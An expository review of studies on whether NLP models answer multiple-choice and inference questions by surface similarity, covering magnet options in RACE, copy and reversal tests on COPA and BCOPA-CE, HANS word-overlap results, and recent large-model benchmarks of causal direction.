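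The control is also imperfect because its random sentences were wrong alternatives from other questions, whereas the copies were premises. The two kinds of sentence might differ in ways that affect their scores. Using premises from other questions as the random sentences would remove this difference. The added options would then differ only in whether they match the question's own premise.

### Magnet options

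A model may tend to choose some options even when they have nothing to do with the question. Lin, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, found many of these "magnet options". They used RACE, a set of nearly 100,000 exam questions about short passages, with four options each. Their fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa models scored each option separately, as in COPA.

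Lin and colleagues collected 8,372 options from other passages and tried each one on 346 questions. For each option they calculated an interference score, the share of questions on which the model scored it higher than all four original options. Some options had interference scores around 0.8, so the model would choose them on about 80% of the questions. If the model made mistakes without any consistent preference, every irrelevant option would have about the same interference score.

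The strongest magnets were options such as "all the above". An encoder that scores each option separately has no access to the other options, so it can only learn how often such an option is right. Ordinary sentences could also be magnets. For example, "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" had an average interference score of about 0.34, although probably few of the passages were about a movie.

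To measure the damage, Lin and colleagues replaced one wrong option in every test question with a magnet:

| Model | Original questions (%) | With "A, B and C" (%) | With the movie sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 68.1 | 16.7 | 52.4 |
| ALBERT-large | 75.2 | 6.4 | 50.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6 | 29.7 | 79.8 |

Twenty people answered a small sample of these questions. They scored 90% on ordinary questions and 94% on those with a magnet, perhaps because an irrelevant option is easier to rule out than the one it replaced.

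Similarity cannot explain why a model keeps choosing the same sentence about a movie across hundreds of unrelated passages. The cause must be something in the sentence itself, much like the token cues that Kavumba and colleagues found in COPA. This could also explain why BERT sometimes chose random sentences in Han and Wang's control, though nobody seems to have checked whether the same few sentences accounted for most of those cases.

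Lin and colleagues also compared interference scores for the same options before and after fine-tuning on RACE questions. For BERT-base, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.023, so the preferences arose during fine-tuning rather than carrying over from pretraining.

A small change to the training removed most of the effect. Lin and colleagues added a fifth option to every training question, drawn at random from the 400 strongest magnets, and fine-tuned the smaller version of each model again. BERT-base's accuracy on questions where "A, B and C" replaced a wrong option rose from 9.4% to 57.6%, while its accuracy on the original questions hardly changed (61.4% before and 60.1% after). The retrained models also became less likely to choose 600 other magnets not used in the training.

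The retrained BERT-base scored 67.0% with the movie sentence, higher than on the original questions. It had learned to reject magnets, so replacing a wrong option with a magnet now made the question easier, as it may have done for people.

Ordinary RACE questions do not offer options taken from other passages, so the original training never penalized the models for scoring such options high. COPA's training questions likewise do not offer copies of the premise. A few hundred examples with copies might well teach BERT to reject them, and it could then pass Han and Wang's test while still choosing answers by topic on all other questions.

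### A graded series of wrong options

A better experiment would add wrong options that are progressively less similar to the premise. For the toe question, the series could be:

- a copy: "The man broke his toe."
- a paraphrase in other words: "One of his toes got fractured."
- a sentence on the same topic that is not a cause: "The man's other toes were not hurt."
- the premise of an unrelated question: "The café ran out of milk."

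An experimenter would add one of these at a time and calculate the share of right answers that the model loses to it. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of losses:

| Added option | Topic matching | Copy detection | Unfamiliar input | Magnet sentences | Causal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Nearly all | Many | Varies between training runs | Depends on the sentence | Almost none |
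| Paraphrase | Nearly all | Few | May vary between runs | Depends on the sentence | Almost none |
| Same topic, not a cause | Many | Few | Few | Depends on the sentence | Almost none |
| Unrelated premise | Almost none | Almost none | Few | Depends on the sentence | Almost none |

The paraphrase separates topic matching from copy detection, because it keeps the premise's meaning but changes most of the words. It doesn't fully separate topic matching from a reaction to unfamiliar input, because COPA's alternatives don't restate the premise either. The same-topic sentence does this better, because COPA's wrong alternatives are roughly of this kind. A model fine-tuned on COPA has seen hundreds of them and learned to score them below the right answer. If it still prefers a same-topic sentence when the topic is unusually close to the premise, unfamiliar input is a weak explanation.

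To detect magnets, the experimenter could offer the same sentence as an answer option for many different premises. If the sentence were a magnet, the model would choose it for most of them. A model that matched topics would choose it only for premises on the same topic.

The same-topic sentence has to be more similar to the premise than the right answer is, or even a model that chose purely by topic would not pick it. The experimenter would need to check this for every question, preferably with more than one measure of similarity. People would also have to confirm that the sentence is neither a cause nor an effect of the event in the premise. A trip to the doctor, for example, is close in topic to a broken toe, but a model asked for the cause might choose it by confusing cause with effect rather than by matching topics.

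COPA has enough questions to measure the differences that matter in the table, which would be much larger than the margins of error. BERT answers about 348 questions correctly, so its 83% loss has a margin of error of about four points. The margin for DeBERTa's 15% loss is about three points.

The study closest to such a comparison is *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which uses RACE. It replaced all three wrong options of each test question in two ways. One version used phrases copied from the passage, and the other used options that a text generator produced from the passage and the question.

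In one passage, a boy named Everett wants a town councilor to fund a skateboard park. The question is what he was trying to persuade the councilor to do. The copied options include "build the ramps", and the generated ones include "buy the old school".

| Model | Original options (%) | Phrases copied from the passage (%) | Generated options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 68.5 | 32.9 | 56.3 |
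| XLNet | 79.9 | 44.0 | 64.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 83.7 | 48.8 | 68.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 86.0 | 52.0 | 70.9 |
| People (samples of 50) | 100 | 95.9 | 93.9 |

On average, the models lost 44.5% of their original accuracy to the copied phrases and 18.0% to the generated options. Si and colleagues think the copied phrases lowered accuracy more because the models rely heavily on matching text. Exact wording seems to draw these models to an answer much more than topic alone does, which favors copy detection over topic matching as an explanation of Han and Wang's result.

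But Si and colleagues chose phrases that looked like answers to the question. They trained a version of ALBERT to find such phrases in the passage, then picked three of its top 20 suggestions that shared few words with the right answer or with each other. The copied options were therefore plausible for reasons besides their wording, and the text generator may have written less plausible ones. Separating the effect of wording from that of content would require copied and reworded versions of the same phrases.

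The stronger models also lost less accuracy to copied phrases, with ALBERT losing 39.5% of its accuracy and BERT 52.0%. But the models all lost nearly the same share to the generated options, between 17.6% and 19.0%. RoBERTa and ALBERT were therefore not proportionally better than BERT at rejecting new options on the right topic.

### Recent models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the copy test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The derivation above would not apply to most of these models anyway, because a chatbot normally receives all the options together. Adding one can change how it rates the others, and it may detect that an option merely repeats the question. An experimenter could avoid this by having the model rate each option in a separate prompt. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each option would work less well, because language models tend to assign higher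 probabilities to text that has just appeared in the prompt, which would favor the copy whatever the question was.

Other recent tests add or design wrong options to attract a model. *OI-Bench* (Liou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds an option that contains an instruction to choose it, often with a promise or a threat, so the test measures obedience to instructions rather than reliance on semantic similarity.

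*SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the same-topic step. It contains 2,831 questions about the direct causes of news events, each with four options and a collection of articles to read. Some wrong options share people or keywords with the event, and others describe later events or background. For the event "Videos of the assassination circulated on social media", the right answer is that a man fired twice at Shinzo Abe, and one wrong option is that the shooter used a handmade gun.

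The best system in the competition scored 0.95 out of 1, so related but non-causal options can't be a serious obstacle to every current system. Cao and colleagues say that such options mislead models more often when the models read the full articles. They base this on a trial in which GPT-4 scored 68.7% with the full articles and 70.4% with summaries, and two other models also did better with summaries. But the full articles were much longer as well as more distracting, and the scores are not broken down by type of wrong option, so the trial can't separate the effect of distraction from that of length.

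Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, do provide that breakdown. They took 4,145 short passages from four existing datasets and added three questions to each. One asks for a cause or effect given in the passage, which they call causal discovery. Another asks what a new action would lead to (intervention), and the last asks what would have happened if some past event had been different (counterfactual). Every question has one right answer and one wrong option of each of these types:

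- An irrelevant fact is true according to the passage but has no causal link to the question.
- An unfounded statement adds something that the passage does not support.
- A contradictory statement conflicts with the passage or the question.
- A causal reversal swaps cause and effect.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.5% of the causal discovery questions correctly, 81.9% of the intervention questions and 73.1% of the counterfactual ones. People scored 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0%. If a model's mistakes had nothing to do with the type of option, each type would account for about 25% of them. The actual shares, without examples in the prompt, were:

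| Wrong option chosen | Gemini 3 Pro, discovery (%) | Gemini 3 Flash, discovery (%) | Qwen3-4B, discovery (%) | Gemini 3 Pro, counterfactual (%) | Gemini 3 Flash, counterfactual (%) | Qwen3-4B, counterfactual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 57.8 | 45.6 | 55.4 | 33.6 | 16.5 | 24.2 |
| Unfounded statement | 23.7 | 28.9 | 22.2 | 42.8 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| Contradictory statement | 8.2 | 12.0 | 5.7 | 17.7 | 26.3 | 33.9 |
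| Causal reversal | 10.4 | 13.6 | 16.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.2 |

In about half of their mistakes on causal discovery, the models chose an irrelevant fact. Li and colleagues conclude that true but irrelevant details distract the models. This would fit topic matching, but a simpler explanation is that the models check facts well and judge causes badly, which would produce the same mistakes without any use of similarity. Checking the passage is enough to reject an unfounded or contradictory statement, but an irrelevant fact passes that check and is wrong only because it has no causal link. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got only 6.5% of these questions wrong, so it chose an irrelevant fact on fewer than 4 questions in 100.

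The causal reversals are closer to Han and Wang's copy, because they tend to restate the event in the question. For example, one option for why Aimery of Cyprus adopted the title of king in 1196 is that his adopting the title led the Pope to call him king in a letter. If the models chose by similarity, options like this should be among the wrong answers they choose most often. But reversals account for at most 17% of the mistakes in causal discovery and at most 7% in the counterfactual questions. This is some evidence against simple topic matching in recent models, although Li and colleagues did not measure how similar the options were to the questions.

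The Aimery question also has a faulty answer key. According to the passage, Aimery may have become king around April or May, because he already appears as king in a letter from that December. The letter is evidence for the date, but the key lists it as the cause of his becoming king seven months earlier. A model that got the order of events right would have chosen the reversal and been marked wrong. Such errors are probably uncommon, since people agreed with the key on nearly all of the 100 causal discovery questions they answered. But even a few could matter when a model makes so few mistakes.

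In one follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues took 500 passages, marked the sentences needed to answer each question, and repeated those sentences in the prompt. Three small models made fewer mistakes overall but chose more reversals at all three levels of question. Qwen3-4B, for example, went from 22 to 35 reversals on the intervention questions. Li and colleagues suspect that the repeated sentences made the models more likely to choose options containing the same words, regardless of the direction of causation.

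## Hiding or reversing the question

Similarity has no direction, so a model that chose answers by similarity would give the same answer whether the question asked for a cause or an effect. To test for this, Han and Wang gave the encoders the wrong question on about half of the COPA test items. They also built a new test in which the right answer depends on whether the question asks for a cause or an effect.

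### Asking a random question

The order of the premise and the alternative in the input is the encoders' only sign of whether the question is about a cause or an effect. Han and Wang hid the question by choosing that order at random for each item, so about half of the 500 items kept their original question and the rest received the opposite one. In the toe item, for example, a model might have to choose an effect of "The man broke his toe" from the dropped hammer and the torn sock. Neither answers that question, but Han and Wang still counted the hammer as correct.

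A model that used the question should score as well as before on the unchanged items. On the changed ones it should have no reason to prefer either alternative, so it should pick the original answer about half of the time. If its normal accuracy is a percent, its score should fall to

(50 + a) / 2

DeBERTa normally scores 91.6%. Its expected score here is 70.8%, a fall of 20.8 points, but its score fell by 3.8 points, or 18% of the expected fall.

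| System | Normal accuracy (%) | Expected with a random question (%) | Actual with a random question (%) | Share of the expected fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 69.5 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.3 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 19 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 88.0 | 69.0 | 80.2 | 41 |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.6 | 70.8 | 87.8 | 18 |
| Causal statistics | 70.8 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 93 |

Randomizing the question barely changed BERT's performance. The performance of the system based on causal statistics fell by almost as much as it should have, because that system counts words that appear as causes separately from words that appear as effects.

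The same figures give a rough score for the changed items alone. If the unchanged items are as hard as the test as a whole, that score is twice the random-question score minus the normal accuracy. By this estimate, DeBERTa still chose the original answer on 84.0% of the items with the wrong question, RoBERTa on 79.3%, ALBERT on 72.4%, BERT on 68.5% and the causal statistics on 51.4%.

### Why COPA seldom needs the question type

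Similarity is not needed to explain these results. COPA's wrong alternatives rarely have a causal link to the premise in either direction, so a model can ignore the direction of the link and still answer correctly. Fine-tuning on questions like these also does little to reward a model for learning direction.

DeBERTa could therefore have learned that dropped hammers and broken toes are cause and effect, and still choose the hammer when the question asks for a result. That mistake would be a gap in its causal reasoning rather than topic matching.

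The expected score of 50% on the changed items is also uncertain, because some causal links run both ways. In one COPA item, a woman hums because she is in a good mood. Humming might also improve her mood, so a careful person asked for a result of the humming could reasonably choose "She was in a good mood" again. The causal statistics scored close to 50% on the changed items, which suggests that such cases are uncommon. But that system gets about three in ten ordinary questions wrong, so its answers are only a rough guide to which links are plausible in reverse.

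Han and Wang's suspicion came partly from a question in the development set that BERT got wrong. The premise is "The woman banished the children from her property", and the question asks for the cause. The right answer is that the children trampled through her garden, but BERT chose "The children hit a ball into her yard". Han and Wang label this choice an effect and suggest that BERT confused cause with effect. But hitting a ball into her yard sounds more like another reason to banish the children than a result of banishing them. A proper test for this confusion needed wrong alternatives that were clearly right answers to the opposite question.

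### BCOPA-CE

Han and Wang built such a test, BCOPA-CE. Five fluent English speakers with a background in language processing wrote one new event for each of the 500 COPA test questions. The event had to be a plausible answer to the opposite question. The writers followed rules on length and word overlap similar to those for Balanced COPA.

One COPA item has the premise "The accident was my fault" and asks for the effect. The right answer is "I felt guilty" and the wrong one is "I pressed charges". Han and Wang's version replaces the wrong answer with a cause of the premise, "I was absent-minded". The resulting triplet of premise, cause and effect gives two questions, one asking for the effect of the premise and the other for its cause. Both offer "I felt guilty" and "I was absent-minded" as answers. The 500 triplets produce 1,000 questions.

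A model that ignores order must score exactly 50% on this test. Let s(x, y) be the score that a model gives when sentence x comes first, as the supposed cause, and y comes second, as the supposed effect. Take a premise p with cause c and effect e:

- For the cause question, the model compares s(c, p) with s(e, p).
- For the effect question, it compares s(p, c) with s(p, e).

If order makes no difference, s(c, p) equals s(p, c) and s(e, p) equals s(p, e). The two comparisons are identical, so the model picks the same alternative both times. In every triplet, that alternative is right for one question and wrong for the other, so the model gets 500 of the 1,000 questions right.

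Cosine similarity is one such score, no matter how precisely it measures topic. The result also applies to a model that detects causal links perfectly but not their direction, and to a model whose scores change with the order but never enough to change its choice.

Accuracy above 50% shows how often a model must have distinguished the two questions. Let B be the share of triplets in which it gets both questions right and N the share in which it gets both wrong. In the remaining triplets it gets one right, so its accuracy a (now as a fraction of 1) is

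a = B + (1 − B − N) / 2

Rearranging this gives B = 2a − 1 + N. Since N cannot be negative, the model answers at least 2a − 1 of the triplets correctly both ways and gives the same answer to both questions in at most 2(1 − a) of them.

| Model | COPA (%) | BCOPA-CE (%) | Triplets right both ways, at least (%) | Same answer to both questions, at most (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 69.5 | 51.5 | 3.0 | 97.0 |
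| RoBERTa-large | 86.3 | 73.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 88.0 | 80.5 | 61.0 | 39.0 |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.6 | 72.3 | 44.6 | 55.4 |

BERT's score, near 50%, is almost what the proof predicts for a model that ignores order. Guessing would produce a similar score, but BERT is not guessing on COPA, and the random question barely changed its score there. The most likely explanation is that BERT usually picks whichever sentence it relates more strongly to the premise and keeps that choice when the question changes.

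The other encoders clearly use order. DeBERTa got both questions right in at least 223 of the 500 triplets, and a symmetric measure of similarity couldn't do that for any of them. But DeBERTa scored 19.3 points lower here than on COPA and fell behind ALBERT, which it beats on COPA. Evidently, a model can do well on COPA without being good at telling causes from effects.

BCOPA-CE also shows that the objection to the random-question test was partly right, because DeBERTa, RoBERTa and ALBERT distinguish cause from effect more often when the answer depends on the distinction. The random-question test suggests that DeBERTa uses the question on only about 18% of items, but on BCOPA-CE it responded correctly to the change of question in at least 44.6% of triplets. The corresponding figures are 19% and 46.0% for RoBERTa, and 41% and 61.0% for ALBERT.

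The four encoders still rank in the same order on both tests, with ALBERT first and BERT last. ALBERT's pretraining on sentence order may partly explain its lead, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole lead to this training.

### Are the new questions fair?

People found BCOPA-CE no harder than COPA. For the check in the paper's appendix, Han and Wang divided nine people into three groups of three and took the majority answer in each group:

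| Questions | Majority answer right (%) | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Original COPA test questions | 98.0 | 0.919 |
| Original question, new wrong alternative | 99.0 | 0.893 |
| Opposite question, new right answer | 100 | 0.890 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two people, corrected for chance, and values near 0.9 are very high. The perfect score on the opposite questions shows that the newly written events are convincing answers, so the encoders' lower scores can't be due to bad items.

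A low score on BCOPA-CE does not prove that a model matches topics. For example, DeBERTa was asked for the cause of "The man's voice projected clearly throughout the auditorium". It wrongly chose "Everyone heard him" over "He spoke into the microphone", although it had chosen the microphone on the original COPA item, where the other option was that he greeted the audience. DeBERTa may have chosen "Everyone heard him" because it is close in topic to the premise, or because it is a likely effect of the premise.

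Han and Wang hid one word at a time in the right answer to the original item and measured how much this changed the probability DeBERTa gave that answer. Hiding "he" or "spoke" changed it most, although "microphone" explains why the voice carried. This suggests that DeBERTa got the item right for a poor reason, but it is a single example, which they chose to illustrate the problem.

Splitting the 1,000 questions by similarity would help to distinguish a model that matches topics from one that recognises causal links but not their direction. The first would fail when the right answer is the less similar sentence, and the second when the right answer has the weaker causal link. People could rate the strength of the links. The questions each model would fail would overlap but not be identical.

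A model could also score well by using a shortcut. As in Balanced COPA, an alternative's words alone cannot predict the answer, but its words together with the question type might. "I felt guilty" sounds like a reaction and "I was absent-minded" sounds like an explanation, so a model could choose the reaction whenever the question asks for an effect, without using the premise. It could learn this from COPA's training questions if their correct effects mention feelings more often than their correct causes do. Han and Wang do not report a test without the premise, so we don't know how much this shortcut could contribute to scores such as ALBERT's 80.5%.

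### More causal knowledge, and the question in words

If the encoders fail because they have too little causal knowledge, teaching them more should help. Hosseini, Broniatowski and Diab (2021), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Models for Cause-Effect Relation Classification*, tried this with two collections of everyday knowledge, ATOMIC and GLUCOSE. ATOMIC covers events, objects and social interactions, and GLUCOSE explains the causes and effects of events in short stories. They turned the entries into ordinary sentences and continued pretraining BERT and RoBERTa on them by having the models fill in hidden words. They then fine-tuned the models on COPA's development questions.

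At first, all of Hosseini and colleagues' models scored close to 50% on BCOPA-CE. The scores did not reflect the models' knowledge of causes, because the input did not indicate the question type. Han and Wang had indicated it by putting the supposed cause first, but Hosseini and colleagues did not indicate it in any way. Their models therefore received the same input for "What was the cause?" and "What happened as a result?", and gave the same answer to both.

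They fixed this by adding "It is because" to the cause questions and "As a result," to the effect questions. The accident example would then test whether "I was absent-minded" or "I felt guilty" goes better with "The accident was my fault. It is because". The average scores over eight training runs were:

| Extra pretraining | BERT-large (%) | RoBERTa-large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 56.5 |
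| ATOMIC, events only | 53.2 | 64.2 |
| ATOMIC, all entries | 53.5 | 61.8 |
| GLUCOSE | 54.7 | 66.1 |

By the formula above, RoBERTa answered at least 13.0% of the triplets correctly both ways without the extra pretraining and at least 32.2% with GLUCOSE. The gain may not come entirely from causal knowledge, because one of the phrases used to turn ATOMIC entries into sentences also begins "as a result", so the extra pretraining gave the model practice with wording that later indicated the question type.

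RoBERTa's 56.5% is far below the 73.0% that Han and Wang report for the same model. One likely reason is that Hosseini and colleagues, going by their description, added the prompts only to the test questions. If so, the model didn't learn to use the prompts during fine-tuning and had to rely on what it had learned about "because" and "as a result" during pretraining. Han and Wang's models saw the cause first throughout fine-tuning. Hosseini and colleagues' RoBERTa was also weaker on ordinary COPA questions, scoring 74.1% compared with 86.3% in Han and Wang's experiments.

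Hosseini and colleagues compare their best result only with Han and Wang's BERT models. It beats those but not Han and Wang's plain RoBERTa, which had no extra causal knowledge. So the way researchers present the question seems to matter at least as much as the added knowledge. Han and Wang's remedy was to change the training loss, which brought RoBERTa to 83.9%.

### Causal direction in large language models

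Chatbots receive the question in words, so researchers can reverse it by swapping the two events. A fair score should count a pair of reversed questions as solved only if the model gets both right. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) applies this rule to pairs of prompts that contain the same study and evidence but ask about different causal claims. A model that responds only to whether the evidence sounds favorable gives both prompts the same label, so it gets at most one right.

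Many tests of direction instead ask yes-or-no questions about one pair of events at a time. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) took 276 causes and effects from online arguments about climate change and had nine models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, fill in the steps between each cause and its effect. The models produced 83,688 links, and Allein and colleagues then asked each model about its own links in both directions.

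The models confirmed most of the links in the original direction but also accepted about half of the reversed ones. Allein and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle with direction, though they note that some of the reversed links are true. For example, warming melts ice, and with less ice the Earth reflects less sunlight and warms further. We can't say what share of the reversed links a good reasoner should accept without knowing how many are true.

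Another result from the same study avoids this problem. "Does A cause B?" and "Is B caused by A?" mean the same thing, so a model should answer both the same way, whether or not the link is real. On two measures of disagreement, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.09 to 0.24 for links in the original direction and 0.25 to 0.51 for reversed links. The wording, perhaps the order of the events, therefore influenced many of the answers. Similarity cannot explain this, because both versions mention the same two events.

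Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, used six published causal graphs as a fixed answer key. These are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and they covered subjects including medicine, ecology and industry. A simple causal graph might have an arrow from exposure to a virus to infection, and another from infection to a positive test. The researchers took every ordered pair of variables in each graph and asked 12 open-weight models, with about 4 to 72 billion parameters, whether the first variable directly causes the second.

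The models wrongly said yes to 36.0% of reversed links and to 40.0% of indirect links presented as direct, such as the claim that exposure directly causes a positive test. They also said yes to 28.2% of the other pairs with no direct link. Most of the 36.0% therefore reflects a general tendency to say yes rather than a failure to notice direction. Forced-choice tests like BCOPA-CE avoid this problem because a model cannot accept both alternatives.

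The models took some account of direction but did not use it reliably. If they had ignored it, they would have accepted reversed links as often as real ones. Both the smaller and the larger models accepted an average of at least 43% of real links on every graph, and the average reached 83% for the larger models on the smallest graph. The models were also overconfident, giving a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 84.6% of the reversed links they wrongly accepted.

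Kumar and colleagues then made four of the models choose between "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no direct link". The models could no longer accept both directions, but only Gemma 4 31B produced a more accurate graph as a result. In the largest graph, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B found none of the links that ran from the second variable to the first. The imbalance between the two directions in that graph could explain some of this, but the models may also have assumed that the first variable was the cause. The answer key may also be missing real links that the experts who drew the graphs left out.

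Correct answers are clearer for everyday events. *ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) joined 600 pairs of sentences in both orders with "so", "because", "then" and "after". For example, "The coffee was bitter, so the child spit the coffee out" is sensible, but swapping the two events makes it absurd. Fifteen native speakers rated each combination from 1 to 10, and the word they rated highest counted as correct. A third of the pairs shared a topic but had no causal or temporal link. The words in these pairs were associated about as strongly as those in the causal pairs, so counting related words would not identify the causal pairs.

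When GPT-4o rated the same sentences without any examples in the prompt, it gave the correct word its highest rating in 78% of the "so" cases and 72% of the "because" cases. Miliani and colleagues found that most of its mistakes got the order of events right but confused time with cause, such as preferring "so" where people preferred "then". GPT-4o therefore got the direction right more often than it chose the correct word.

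GPT-4o's accuracy on the "so" cases fell to 16% when it had to fill in the missing word instead of rating sentences. The printed version of that prompt lists "thus" as an option instead of "so", which may explain part of the drop. Miliani and colleagues did not test any models that reason before answering.

The strongest recent result comes from a study of a different question. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) needed answers with known errors, so they had a model insert mistakes into answers by OpenAI's o3. One kind of mistake swapped a cause with its effect. For example, a statement that high inflation forced a central bank to raise interest rates would become one that raising rates forced inflation up.

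Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the original answers with the altered ones. It chose the original in 96.6% of cases and the version with the swapped cause in 0.9%, and rated the rest as ties. The two versions share a topic and nearly all their words, so similarity to the question could not have produced this result.

The comparison was easier than BCOPA-CE in one respect, because the model was given both versions and only had to decide which was better. It might also have found the error by noticing that the swapped sentence contradicted the rest of a long answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had the smaller Gemini 3 Flash improve the altered answers without telling it what was wrong. It corrected the inserted mistake in 86.3% of cases, though this figure averages over four kinds of mistake, only one of which was a swapped cause.

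Gemini 3.1 Pro's result agrees with METER, where Li and colleagues found that reversed causes made up only a small share of Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes. The models that accepted many reversed links were mostly older or smaller, and they judged short phrases with no surrounding text. Their yes-or-no answers may also understate what they have learned, because Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, could often read the correct answer from a model's internal state when its written answer was wrong.

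## Word overlap and missing words in natural language inference

In natural language inference, a model can answer that a hypothesis follows from a premise whenever most of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. Word overlap is a crude measure of similarity and, like cosine similarity, ignores who did what to whom. For example, "The actor paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the actor" contain the same words but describe different events.

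In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for this with a set of sentence pairs called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They designed it to test models trained on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs in which crowd workers wrote hypotheses for sentences taken from many kinds of English text.

### How HANS separates overlap from inference

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models had learned one or more of these rules:

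- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would then entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would then entail "The artist slept".

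All three inferences are wrong, but the rules work well on MNLI. Its training set has 2,419 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and the hypothesis follows in 2,158 of them, or 89%. In 133 of the other 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could still learn the overlap rule and add another about negation.

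McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 pairs in HANS from 30 templates. For each rule, the hypothesis follows in five templates and does not follow in the other five. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise in every pair, so overlap does not indicate the answer. A model that relied on overlap alone would always answer "follows", scoring 100% on the half of the test where that is correct and 0% on the other half. HANS also has no pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student". Its nouns and verbs combine sensibly in either order, so a model cannot judge the hypothesis by plausibility.

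BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it got 95% to 99% of the pairs right when the hypothesis followed. When the hypothesis did not follow, it got only 16%, 4% and 16% right for the three rules. Its overall accuracy of about 55% is close to chance, but the large gap between the two kinds of pairs shows that it was not guessing.

BERT sometimes departed from the rules. It was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of the pairs that only swapped subject and object. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, but unlike BERT, they were about as accurate when the hypothesis followed (75%) as when it didn't (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

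BERT could learn the distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs of the same kinds to the training data, it scored close to 100% on all parts of HANS. When they left some kinds of sentence out of the added data, it still failed on some of those.

You can tell little from a model's MNLI score about whether it uses word overlap. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared copies of BERT with similar MNLI scores and found that their accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs where the hypothesis does not follow ranged from 5% to 55%. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that encoders tend to start using the overlap rule early in fine-tuning and stop using it later, while their scores on ordinary questions hardly change. Larger encoders also used it less.

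HANS does not show whether a failing model relies on shared words or on similar meaning, because its sentence pairs share both words and topic. The two are hard to separate even in recent models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared the vector for a sentence with the vectors for a paraphrase and for a sentence that reused most of the words but meant something else. The sentence with the shared words was often closer than the paraphrase. Even models trained to measure similarity had trouble when sentences differed in who did what to whom. These results are about the vectors, not the models' answers to inference questions.

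### Later models on HANS

Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, again trained BERT on MNLI. It scored 52% on HANS and answered "follows" on 94.7% of the pairs. GPT-4o, which they did not fine-tune or give any examples, scored 82%.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports results separately for the half of the pairs in which the hypothesis follows ("yes" in the table) and the half in which it does not ("no"). The table shows the results without examples in the prompt, with the original BERT for comparison.

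| Model | Overlap, yes (%) | Overlap, no (%) | Subsequence, yes (%) | Subsequence, no (%) | Constituent, yes (%) | Constituent, no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 95 | 16 | 99 | 4 | 98 | 16 |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.0 | 42.2 | 99.7 | 6.0 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9 | 96.2 | 57.9 | 73.9 | 48.8 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.5 | 83.8 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 67.5 | 40.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81.3 | 97.7 | 88.6 | 48.6 | 77.9 | 47.2 |
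| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 73.5 | 96.7 | 80.0 |

Llama 2 13B behaved much like BERT. Mistral 7B did the opposite and rejected many hypotheses that do follow, which an overlap rule cannot explain. GPT-4 made no mistakes on the lexical overlap pairs where the hypothesis does not follow. Its lowest score was on the subsequence pairs, some of which also mislead people. For example, many readers of the premise "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager" will at first think the actors presented the professors.

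A few examples in the prompt can make a large model's results resemble BERT's. Yuan and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B three solved questions from MNLI. Its accuracy on the "no" pairs fell from 35–54% to below 4%, while its accuracy on the "yes" pairs rose to almost 100%. It still scored 57.8% on ordinary MNLI questions, so it was not answering "follows" to everything.

Training can have a similar effect. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MNLI, then trained it further on pairs written by another copy of the model. When they selected these pairs so that the hypothesis followed if and only if word overlap was complete, the model's accuracy on overlap pairs where the hypothesis does not follow dropped towards zero. Without this selection, training on the generated pairs did not consistently make the model worse on HANS.

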